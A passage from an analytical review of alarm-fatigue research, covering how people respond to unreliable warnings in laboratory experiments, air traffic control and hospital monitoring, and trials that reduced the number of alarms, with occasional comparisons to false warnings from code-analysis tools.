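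The crossover estimate also depends on very few studies. All nine negative effects in Rein and colleagues' data came from two studies by the same research group with very similar tasks, and one of the two was the published version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Without those effects, there would be no crossover to estimate. The safest conclusion is that a poor aid can be worse than none for a busy person, but 0.70 is not a well-established boundary, and a designer can learn almost nothing from it about how many false warnings are acceptable.

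### Good aids, used badly

People may not get full value from an aid even when its reliability is above the crossover. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had people judge whether a signal was present, either with no aid or with one that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's judgements. Bartlett and McCarley also compared each result with the best an ideal decision-maker could have achieved with the same aid. People fell far short of that ideal with the two better aids but came close to it with the 60% aid.

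This happened because people gave too little weight to the aid's advice. An aid that is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question is only slightly better than a coin toss, so someone who largely disregards it loses almost no accuracy. Someone who disregards an aid that is right 96% of the time loses much more, so the same habit did more harm as the aids improved.

An earlier experiment, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, compared people's results with several models of how two sources of evidence might be combined, from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. The aid had a d′ of 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present half the time and it was unbiased. It also gave a confidence level. People who used it still performed nearly as poorly as the least efficient models predicted, and they used the aid less efficiently than people working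 in pairs used each other's judgments.

This problem differs from alarm fatigue because it occurred with aids that were rarely wrong. If it also applies to warnings about code, a toolmaker who raises precision from 85% to 96% should expect users to benefit less than one would predict from those figures.

People can also give an aid too much weight. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they were still responding to worthless ones at the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display that people were judging. A warning placed next to a line of code may likewise be harder to ignore than the same warning in a separate list.

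### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues' experiment, in which false alarms did more damage than misses, included a group without an alarm, so the bad alarms can be compared with having none. Students without an alarm reported failures after 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds for students whose alarm missed failures and 1.9 seconds for those whose alarm gave false alarms. The false alarms also made students less accurate, with a d′ of 2.0 compared with 3.0 for the group without an alarm.

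Participants would have done better with the alarm switched off. They were slow because they checked the gauge first, and they also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. They still reported 93% of the failures the alarm announced, so counting only unanswered alarms would have missed most of the harm.

Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their cockpit experiment. Pilots were better at spotting aircraft on a collision course with the alert that gave four false alarms for every miss (d′ = 3.4) than with the balanced one (d′ = 1.9), and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They also responded about a second later with it when the tracking was easy, a mild "crying wolf" effect. Wickens and Colcombe thought the delay may have helped, because it becomes clearer with time whether two aircraft will meet, but they said they could not fully explain so large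 an improvement.

They concluded that a low alarm threshold was justified because misses had serious consequences. With fewer misses, pilots could stop watching the traffic display and concentrate on flying. The evidence is somewhat limited because each group had only 12 pilots and the two groups took part in separate experiments. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every false alarm as a loss.

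The two studies are compatible if the harm depends on how often the alarm is wrong and how much work it takes to check. About 72% of the cockpit alerts were true, against 56% of the gauge alarms. Dixon and colleagues also deliberately made their gauge hard to read, so students had to do some arithmetic each time they checked it. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their advice to alarms that are right less than half the time, which would include most of the hospital and software systems described so far.

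### Air traffic controllers and the limits of the laboratory

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the "crying wolf" effect among experts at work. It examined flight-track data around 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. If false alerts cause distrust, controllers at the centres with the highest share of them should have missed more of the true alerts or responded to them later.

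They did neither. Those centres did have more unanswered alerts, but there was no evidence that these alerts were true. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on nearly the same data, covers five facilities and adds that those with higher rates of false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close.

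This is strong evidence against assuming that people will stop responding whenever about half of their alarms are false. It is weaker evidence about less reliable alarms. Even at the centre with the most false alerts, 42% were true, while only 13% of the intensive care alarms in Bonafide and colleagues' study were actionable. With only five facilities, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Controllers also watch the traffic themselves, so the alert is a backup for their own monitoring, whereas a developer who runs a static analysis tool usually hasn't searched the code for the same bugs beforehand.

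It is also easy to mistake air traffic controllers' competence for fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA study of several kinds of alert, found that controllers did not respond to most of them. Many of the alerts were very brief. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes unjustified alerts from nuisances, which are correct by the system's rules but need no response. They persist because the system hasn't recognised that the controller has already dealt with the problem.

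Experiments can establish that lower precision makes people slower and less willing to act, because the experimenter controls the precision. They are much weaker evidence of how strong the effect will be at work. The students Manzey and colleagues tested spent less than half an hour with the alarm after their training, and by ignoring it they could lose at most part of a bonus of 8 or 15 euros. Even students whose alarm had 10% precision got about four true alarms every 13 minutes. A nurse or developer may go days without one, and so has far less chance to learn that the alarm is sometimes worth answering.

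These differences could have opposite effects. People should be more willing to answer a doubtful alarm when a patient's life is at stake than students are when playing for points, but months of exposure could make them less willing. Schuler and Yang's students had more or less settled on a response to their alert after about 12 minutes of trials, but someone who uses an alarm every day for a year might settle on a different one.

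## What observation in hospitals shows about nurses' responses

Hospital studies observe nurses who have worked with alarms for years and whose mistakes can kill patients, but these studies lack the control of a laboratory experiment. Researchers don't randomly assign nurses to reliable and unreliable monitors, and a nurse who answers slowly may just have been busy with another patient.

### How many alarms there are

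Drew and colleagues collected a month of records from 77 beds and 461 patients in San Francisco. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms of six kinds, all for heart rhythm disturbances that the hospital considered important enough to announce aloud. They could see all seven available traces of the heart's electrical activity, while the bedside screen showed two. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Pairs of them rated 300 of the alarms separately and agreed on 95%, so the figure doesn't depend much on who did the judging. The false alarm rate varied with the kind of alarm. It was only 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, but 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

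One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged. This patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven traces, and the software undercounted the beats even though the seventh trace was clear. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate that hovered around the upper limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The average per bed is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms any one nurse hears.

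More recent counts are also high. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four intensive care units. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. About 85% were technical, meaning the monitor had lost its signal, often because of a loose sensor. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. By contrast, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* found only about 12 alarms per patient.

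These counts can't show a trend, because some include silent messages and technical faults and others don't. But there is no sign that the problem has gone away. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, reports that about 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in recent syntheses.

### Filming nurses' responses

Alarm logs don't show whether anyone came to check on the patient. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using up to six small cameras in each patient's room. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. A research assistant and then a doctor reviewed nearly all of the roughly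 5,000 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

The average for intensive care combines types of alarm that differ widely in how often they were actionable. Of the low-oxygen alarms, 39% were actionable, compared with only 1% of the heart-rate alarms, even though 95% of the heart-rate alarms were correct. A nurse who treated both types alike would be ignoring useful information about whether an alarm needs action.

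Bonafide and colleagues timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door, but only for potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Most of these alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse couldn't judge the alarm from it.

They then asked whether nurses responded more slowly to patients whose monitors had recently produced many nonactionable alarms. For each alarm, they counted the same patient's nonactionable alarms over the previous two hours and grouped the counts as 0 to 29, 30 to 79, or 80 or more. The lowest group covered rates typical of the half of patients with fewer alarms, and the highest represented the top 5%. They chose these groups because alarms were very unevenly spread across patients and because they expected fatigue to appear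 only when nurses were inundated.

The researchers compared the groups using accelerated failure-time regression, a method for analysing how long something takes to happen. It estimates the factor by which each level of exposure lengthens or shortens response times, assuming that the times in every group follow a curve of the same general shape.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Responses timed | Modelled response time (minutes) | Observed median (minutes) | Time until 75% were answered (minutes) |
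|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily in both units. In each unit, the lowest group differed from the other two by more than chance would explain, but the difference between the middle and highest groups could have been chance. The observed times on the ward show a less regular pattern. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the lowest group, but took nearly an hour to answer 75% of them. So the slowing on the ward was mostly in the alarms that waited longest. The highest group is also small, and if only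 one patient in 20 had such a high alarm rate, a few children may have supplied most of its data.

The regression could not adjust for workload or illness because the study included too few nurses and patients. Either could produce the same pattern without any fatigue. A nurse with three other patients who need attention may be slow to reach a child whose monitor sounds constantly. A restless baby may set off dozens of alarms, and a nurse who can see that the baby is well may not hurry.

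Learning about the individual patient could also slow a fully alert nurse's responses. Suppose a nurse expects one in ten of a patient's alarms to matter, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had already seen ten alarms, one of which mattered. If she reasons consistently, she will lower her estimate to one in 20 after ten more alarms that need no action, or to one in 90 after 80 more instead of ten. A higher count of recent alarms that needed no action therefore also gives her more evidence that the next one won't matter, which makes it hard to separate habituation from well-founded distrust.

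Bonafide and colleagues cited one earlier study with a similar result. In that study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found slower responses to low-oxygen alarms for the quarter of adult orthopaedic patients with the most alarms. Bonafide and colleagues described their own finding as consistent with alarm fatigue and called for a larger study to test other explanations.

### The larger study

Bonafide and colleagues did that study themselves in 2014 and 2015, on one inpatient unit of the same hospital. They filmed about as many nurses as before (38) but 100 patients, for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or 0.4%. This time the analysis considered many possible influences together. The median response time after adjustment was 10.4 minutes, but it varied a great deal with the circumstances:

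| Circumstance | Faster responses (minutes) | Slower responses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | potentially lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | anything else: 10.4 |
| Nurse's assignment | one patient: 3.5 | more than two patients: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | less than a year: 4.4 | a year or more: 8.8 |
| Patient's earlier alarms | at least one had needed intervention: 5.5 | none had: 10.7 |
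| Family in the room | no: 6.3 | yes: 11.7 |
| Patient on the complex care service | yes: 5.3 | no: 11.1 |

In the second study, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, the subject of the first study, had no detectable effect on how quickly nurses responded. This casts doubt on the first study's result for the ward, which may have reflected workload or the patients' condition. It is weaker evidence about intensive care, where the first study found the clearest slowing, because the second study did not cover it.

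Longer exposure to alarms might still matter. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that responses also became slightly slower with every hour of a shift. Both findings could reflect gradual desensitisation, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising alarms that can wait, and people get tired during a shift even without alarms.

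Most of the differences in the table look like reasonable triage. Nurses responded faster to potentially lethal rhythms and to children who had already needed help. They took longer when a parent was present, perhaps because they expected the parent to call them if the child looked worse. Bonafide and colleagues proposed that nurses use such cues to judge quickly and intuitively whether an alarm signals a threat to life. The assignment figures are different, because a nurse with three patients has more places to be and isn't necessarily judging an alarm less serious.

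The hospital's summary also reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and cites this as evidence that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. The finding is impressive given that 99.6% of alarms needed no action, but it is an imperfect test of prediction because an alarm could count as actionable if staff responded and did something. A child whose oxygen dips may need help if the nurse arrives after 30 seconds but have recovered if she arrives after ten minutes. The first study's definition also covered alarms that staff should have acted on but missed. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because reviewers had to recognise those cases from the recording.

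If the nurses had been uniformly desensitised, they would have been slow to answer the serious alarms too. The ten-minute median is a misleading measure of risk because most of the waiting happened when nothing was wrong. The danger comes from any serious alarms the nurses misjudged. With only 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours, the study was far too small to estimate how often that happens.

### Newborns and emergency patients

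*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) covers only the most urgent category of alarm. The study took place in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms, where a camera photographed the door every five seconds. Ten infants had 5,967 critical alarms over 2,369 hours. The nurse was often already in the room. When she wasn't, she arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms.

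Nurses responded to only 26% of critical alarms, but most alarms would have ended before anyone could arrive. Half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within 10 seconds and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms within 6, while nurses who did respond took a median of 55 seconds to arrive. The odds of a response rose by about 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded more often to slow heartbeats than to low oxygen, and much less often to ventilator alarms. They responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to chronically ill ones.

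Waiting to see whether an alarm stops is an easy way to check it, but it is risky in this unit. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking oxygen shortages of more than a minute in very premature infants to death and disability. If a nurse waits a minute and then takes another minute to reach the room, a continuing shortage will have lasted at least two minutes.

Joshi and colleagues also surveyed the unit's nurses, and 56 answered. Only 23% said they went straight to the room when a critical alarm sounded. Most looked at their handheld device first and considered what they knew about the infant. Yet they regarded most critical alarms as clinically relevant and did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. The nurses described something closer to routine sorting than to the severe fatigue one might infer from missing responses alone.

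For *Emergency department monitor alarms rarely change clinical management* (Fleischman, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019), one doctor sat at a staff desk in an American emergency department for 53 hours and recorded what happened after each alarm. There were 1,049 alarms from 146 patients. About 76% correctly described the patient's state, but only 8 (0.8%) changed the patient's care. Staff made no visible response to 64% and silenced 31% without adjusting the settings or sensors. When staff didn't visibly respond, the doctor couldn't tell whether they had missed the alarm or had glanced at it and dismissed it.

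Three-quarters of these alarms were correct, a higher precision than most laboratory alarms had, but staff still passed over most of them because they so seldom required any action. All of the alarms for the gravest conditions, such as a stopped heart or stopped breathing, were false, and these are especially bad alarms for staff to learn to distrust. The alarms that did change care were mostly for blood pressure in patients with bleeding in or around the brain and for breathing in intoxicated patients, all of whom were already clearly at risk.

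Other observers have found similar shares of unanswered alarms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms* describes a study of nine children's nurses over 61 hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room. The headline's "failed" is unfair to a nurse who leaves an alarm to the doctors at the bedside. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61% of intensive care nurses' responses as ineffective before a training programme. That category covered both responding late and silencing or ignoring an alarm without investigating its cause, so it too could include some sensible decisions.

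The Swedish study had enough data to estimate how responses change as alarms become more frequent. Johansson and colleagues found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. Part of that gap comes from the equipment, since staff had to confirm severe alarms at the bedside, while less severe ones stopped automatically if the patient's readings returned to normal.

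Responses to severe alarms were only slightly slower in busy hours. An additional 128 alarms an hour lengthened the median confirmation time by one second. For less severe alarms, about five additional alarms an hour had the same effect. At the two larger hospitals, which averaged an alarm every 30 seconds, doubling the alarms would add about one second to the response to a severe alarm and 25 seconds to the response to a less severe one. The slowing was again selective, but pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't show that anyone looked at the patient, and the data didn't show which alarms were true. Hours with many alarms also tend to have many sick patients.

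### What nurses say they do

Interviews are the best source on why a nurse stayed where she was when an alarm sounded, since cameras and logs can't record her reasons. They can show the reasoning behind a habit, but they can't establish how common it is.

Many nurses describe triaging alarms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, interviewed 15 nurses and 5 managers at a hospital in Beijing. One nurse said that if a patient's alarm had sounded before and the patient had remained stable, he could first attend to someone who needed immediate care. Another, responsible for several patients, said that when several alarms sounded at once she couldn't attend to them all, so she put the emergencies first.

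How nurses triage alarms depends on their experience. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, intensive care nurses recalled that as beginners they had either stopped what they were doing for every alarm or failed to notice one sounding beside them. With time they learned to recognise the device and the urgency from the tone, and to replace an infusion before the pump's alarm went off. Newer nurses in Philadelphia responded faster, but perhaps partly because they did not yet know which alarms could wait.

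Some nurses go further and silence alarms without dealing with the cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) covers a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Sometimes a nurse silences an alarm because reporting it has achieved nothing. One of the Beijing nurses said she might turn the alarm off or stop responding if she told the doctors about a slightly high reading and their answer never changed.

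Turning an alarm off is more dangerous than ignoring it, because nobody else can hear it either. One of the intensive care nurses had seen colleagues switch off blood-pressure monitoring to stop the alarms, so the machine would stay silent however far the pressure fell. The same nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but recovered poorly. A manager in Beijing said that after a patient dies, a nurse may turn off the alarm because the heart rate is zero, and the monitor may keep that setting for the next patient.

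The nurse who admitted to silencing alarms that had recurred for days also described a patient whose alarms were mostly false until, on one occasion, the patient's blood pressure really did collapse. She had left the alarm on. She often wanted to silence alarms, but said that "they should never be turned off". Evidently, nurses can fall into the habit of silencing alarms even when they know the risk.

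Nurses get little feedback that would correct a habit of ignoring alarms. Two of the nurses in Beijing said that harm from a delayed or missing response was rare, and one said this was why she sometimes paid less attention. Because ignoring an alarm usually causes no harm, each ignored alarm seems to confirm that ignoring them is safe. Responsibility can also be unclear. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments said that the whole team was responsible for the alarms, and a doctor there observed that people may not react because they think the alarm is someone else's problem. When that happens, the lack of response looks like fatigue, but the cause is that nobody was in charge of the alarm.

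### Deaths and regulators' alerts

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert on alarm safety in 2013 after receiving reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 resulted in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in a longer hospital stay. The reports usually identified several causes, and alarm fatigue was the most common. According to *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, the Commission also stated in the alert that an intensive care unit may generate thousands of alarms a day, the great majority clinically insignificant. The Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014, and it was still one in 2025.

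The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also warned of deaths after staff silenced patient monitors, according to Drew and colleagues. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* adds that both bodies attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

Federal investigators examined the 2010 death in which nobody on the unit recalled hearing a patient's repeated low-heart-rate alarms. They concluded that the nurses' lack of recall was "indicative of alarm fatigue" and that the fatigue had contributed to the death. The alarms certainly sounded and the patient went without help, but the explanation is less certain, because the investigators inferred fatigue from the missing memories and then used it to explain them. Their explanation would be stronger if they had also shown that these nurses had heard an unusual number of useless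 alarms, or that they answered other alarms late.

In one case in the review by Bråberg and colleagues, staff turned off a patient's alarms after surgery and did not turn them on again, and the patient died of breathing difficulties that nobody recognised. The alarms couldn't sound, so no theory of attention is needed to explain why nobody responded to them. Whether staff turned them off because of earlier false alarms is a separate question.

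Reports like these show that patients die after alarms go unanswered and some of the ways it happens, but not how often. Calculating the risk would require knowing how many serious alarms sounded in the same hospitals over the same period and how many of them staff answered. Hospitals don't report emergencies in which an alarm worked. They also don't usually report ignored alarms that did no harm, which is why 80 of the 98 reported events were deaths. That proportion therefore doesn't measure the risk of death after a missed alarm.

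The number of deaths is also uncertain. The eighty reported deaths in three and a half years average about 23 a year, but *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites an estimate that the true number of harmful events may be up to ten times the number reported. An increase in reported deaths after an alert might only mean that hospitals had started looking for such cases. Even an exact count would not show how many deaths a lower share of false alarms would have prevented, because understaffing, faulty equipment and disabled alarms also contribute.

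### Why these figures are not tolerance limits

Developers who are tired of false warnings can stop using the tool, and the point at which they stop gives some indication of what they will accept. Nurses have to keep using the monitor, and on the units that Bonafide and colleagues filmed in 2012 and 2013, they even needed a doctor's order to change the alarm limits. Nurses who have had enough therefore answer late, silence the alarm or, at worst, disable it.

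People chose the settings that led to 99% of ward alarms needing no action, though nobody decided that this share was acceptable. Fleischman and colleagues blame manufacturers' default limits, which reflect the belief that more monitoring is always safer and which many hospitals leave unchanged. On the gynaecological ward, staff had altered the limits for only 1.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition. The recordings can't show what share of useless alarms would have led the nurses in Philadelphia to disconnect their monitors if they had been free to. They might have done so when half of the alarms were useless, or they might have kept the monitors even at 99% for the sake of the rare alarm that saves a child.

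## Trials in which hospitals cut the number of alarms

If useless alarms lead staff to neglect useful ones, removing the useless ones should make staff respond promptly again. A successful programme could reduce the number of alarms, speed up responses to those that remain, and reduce harm to patients, but most studies measure only the number of alarms.

### Limits, delays and electrodes

The simplest method is to change the default limits on every monitor in a unit. If the oxygen alarm is set at 90%, a patient who is stable at 90% will set it off by drifting to 89%. A slightly lower limit removes alarms like this, which are correct but need no action. A short delay removes alarms for brief dips, including those caused only by the patient moving. In the Dutch neonatal unit, a 10-second delay would have removed about half of the low-oxygen alarms, but it would also have made every remaining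 one 10 seconds late.

*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) reports a randomised trial that tested a lower oxygen limit and a longer delay together in two neuroscience intensive care units. Low-oxygen alarms became less frequent in the unit with the new settings and more frequent in the control unit, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But each group had only one unit, so some other change in either unit could have contributed.

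Mammone's trial also tested whether cleaning the skin and using better electrodes, replaced every day, would reduce false alarms. Electrodes are the adhesive pads that pick up the heart's electrical signal. A loose pad or oily skin weakens the signal, and the monitor may then report a fault or misread interference as a dangerous rhythm. The new routine reduced neither the critical rhythm alarms nor the percentage of them that were false, and alarms for disconnected electrodes increased in both units. Alarms caused by interference fell slightly in both units, so without a control unit the routine might have appeared to reduce them.

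Relias Media's *Although Alarm Fatigue Remains a Problem, Some Progress Is Happening* reports a better result at a community hospital, where alarms fell significantly when staff washed patients' chests, shaved them if necessary and applied new electrodes at the start of a shift. The benefit may depend on how well a unit looked after its electrodes beforehand.

### Switching alarms off and filtering them

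Hospitals can also switch off whole categories of alarm. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a 20-bed transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that changed 17 monitor settings and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell from 88 to 59 per patient per day. Nearly all of the reduction came from switching off eight kinds of rhythm alarm, such as the one for two extra heartbeats in a row. Together, these eight fell from about 27 per patient per day to fewer than one.

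The subtler changes achieved much less. The unit set the monitors to average oxygen readings over 10 seconds, but oxygen alarms stayed at about 10 per patient per day. It also set them to check another sensor for a pulse if they lost the heart's electrical signal, which should prevent false reports that the heart has stopped. But alarms for a stopped heart rose from 323 in the ten weeks before the change to 565 in the ten weeks after.

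Checking one sensor against another is a simple form of algorithmic filtering. More complex software combines several signals to estimate whether an alarm is real. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of seven studies in which such systems reduced false alarms and shortened response times. However, the systems and outcomes varied widely, and Ong and colleagues did not count the review as independent evidence that filtering works.

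Boston Medical Center made one of the largest reported cuts in alarms. According to *Can Alarm Fatigue be Conquered?*, the hospital silenced most low-level warnings, upgraded some others to crisis alarms and allowed nurses to change the limits for individual patients. Fox News (2015) reports that alarms on a 24-bed cardiac unit fell from 88,000 to 10,000 a week, or from about 520 to 60 per bed per day.

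### Adjusting alarms for each patient

Default limits can't suit everyone. A heart-rate limit of 130 is useless for someone like the San Francisco patient whose rate hovered around it for days. Someone has to notice the problem and change the limit, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that competing demands and alarm fatigue may prevent nurses from doing so. If they are right, nurses may be least likely to set individual limits in the units that most need them.

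Setting alarm limits for each patient doesn't always reduce alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites one study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%, and another in which alarms increased after staff individualised the settings. An increase may be appropriate, because a fragile patient may need tighter limits than the default.

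The other option is to stop monitoring patients who don't need it, which removes all of their alarms, useful or not. *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (Bonafide, 2024) describes a trial that randomised 38 hospitals to two ways of discouraging continuous oxygen monitoring in infants with bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, who are not receiving extra oxygen. National guidelines already advise against monitoring these infants continuously, so the trial tested how to get hospitals to stop and not start again.

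An earlier trial combined several of these methods. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018) randomised eight wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Staff on four of them received a list of up to four patients with the most high-priority alarms, and at their daily safety meeting they discussed what to change. They agreed on a change in 62% of 580 discussions. Most often they stopped monitoring the child or monitored only when the child was asleep or unsupervised.

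Children had 135 fewer alarms per day after staff discussed their alarms. A comparison group, whose alarms staff did not discuss, had 38 fewer, probably because the researchers had picked patients when their alarms were most frequent and many would have had fewer later anyway. The difference, 97 alarms per day, is a better estimate of the discussions' effect than 135.

The trial found no clear effect on the wards as a whole. The estimate was two fewer alarms per patient per day, with a confidence interval from seven fewer to six more. Staff discussed an average of only 0.85 patients per ward per day. Bonafide and colleagues calculated that on a 20-bed ward with 1,200 alarms a day, discussions at this rate would remove about 61 alarms (5%), and newly admitted patients with many alarms could easily cancel that out. They recommend changing default settings and delays first, then discussing only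 the patients who still have many alarms.

### Did staff respond faster?

*Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* (Zoler) describes an attempt by Harlem Hospital Center in New York to improve response times by reducing alarms. The hospital changed the default settings on heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators in a 20-bed adult intensive care unit, and taught staff about the new limits and the greater urgency of the remaining alarms. Alarms fell from 4.5 per patient per hour to about 2 after one month and 1.3 after four months. Between the first and fourth months, the share of responses that came within 60 seconds fell from 60% to 12%.

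Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017), a release from the American College of Chest Physicians, reports only that response time did not improve. It says staff collected the data in 20-minute observation periods. At the final alarm rate, a full 20-bed unit would produce about nine alarms in that time, so the 12% could be based on very few alarms unless there were many periods. Neither account gives the number of alarms observed or the share of prompt responses before the programme, and neither mentions a comparison unit. The result is a good reason to doubt that fewer alarms automatically bring faster responses, but it is weak evidence that they slow responses.

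Fewer alarms seemed to help staff in a simulator study, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. In it, 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins while a monitor gave either 18 alarms on its default settings or 11 on settings adjusted to the patient. Participants dealt with 69% of the alarms on the default settings and 87% on the adjusted ones. Those with the adjusted settings also made fewer errors and rated their workload lower.

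However, the adjusted settings removed only alarms that needed no action, so both groups received the same eight actionable alarms. On average, participants responded to about 12 alarms in the default group and between 9 and 10 in the adjusted group. Both averages would be consistent with participants responding to all eight actionable alarms and about half of the others. The response rate could therefore have risen without participants becoming more attentive to the actionable alarms.

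Other studies found faster responses after changes that did more than remove alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, researchers in Istanbul put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive care unit for 15 days. Response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms and from 36 to 30 seconds for medium-priority ones, although repeated alarms fell by only 8% to 10%. If the improvement is real, the reminder probably caused more of it than the small reduction in alarms did. But the nurses knew that researchers were watching them. The control units' average response time to medium-priority alarms and the spread around it were also identical to a tenth of a second on two separate days of observation. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, which makes the comparison hard to trust.

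How an alarm reaches the nurse also matters. Relias Media's *Bedside alarms reduced up to 74% in some units* reports that at Johns Hopkins Hospital, the average length of an alarm fell 23% after every nurse on a unit began carrying a pager for high-priority alarms, and 13% on a unit where only the charge nurse carried one. Some responses may therefore be slow mostly because the right nurse didn't know about the alarm, rather than because of fatigue. Fox News says that nurses in Boston responded quickly to all alarms after the cut in alarms, but gives no times.

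### Were patients safer?

None of these programmes has shown that cutting monitor alarms prevents deaths or injuries. In the Philadelphia trial, none of the children whose alarms staff discussed had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that triggered an emergency call. There were 26 calls to the rapid response team, none related to the alarm changes. These results are reassuring about the safety of removing alarms from selected children, but the trial wasn't designed to show that doing so made them safer.

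The best trial with a safety outcome concerns a different device, the bed or chair alarm that warns staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), eighteen wards in Melbourne switched, in random order, from their usual practice to using fewer of these alarms or none. The trial tested whether falls would increase by more than 2 per 1,000 bed-days, a margin that hospital representatives had chosen by vote.

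On wards that reduced their use of bed alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper confidence limit just under the margin. On wards that aimed to eliminate them, the estimate was 0.90 and the limit was 3.68, so a harmful increase remained possible. Many wards also missed their targets. Those assigned to use no alarms met theirs in only 29 of 45 monthly records. The trial supports using fewer bed alarms, but it doesn't show whether staff respond better to heart monitors when they give fewer false alarms.

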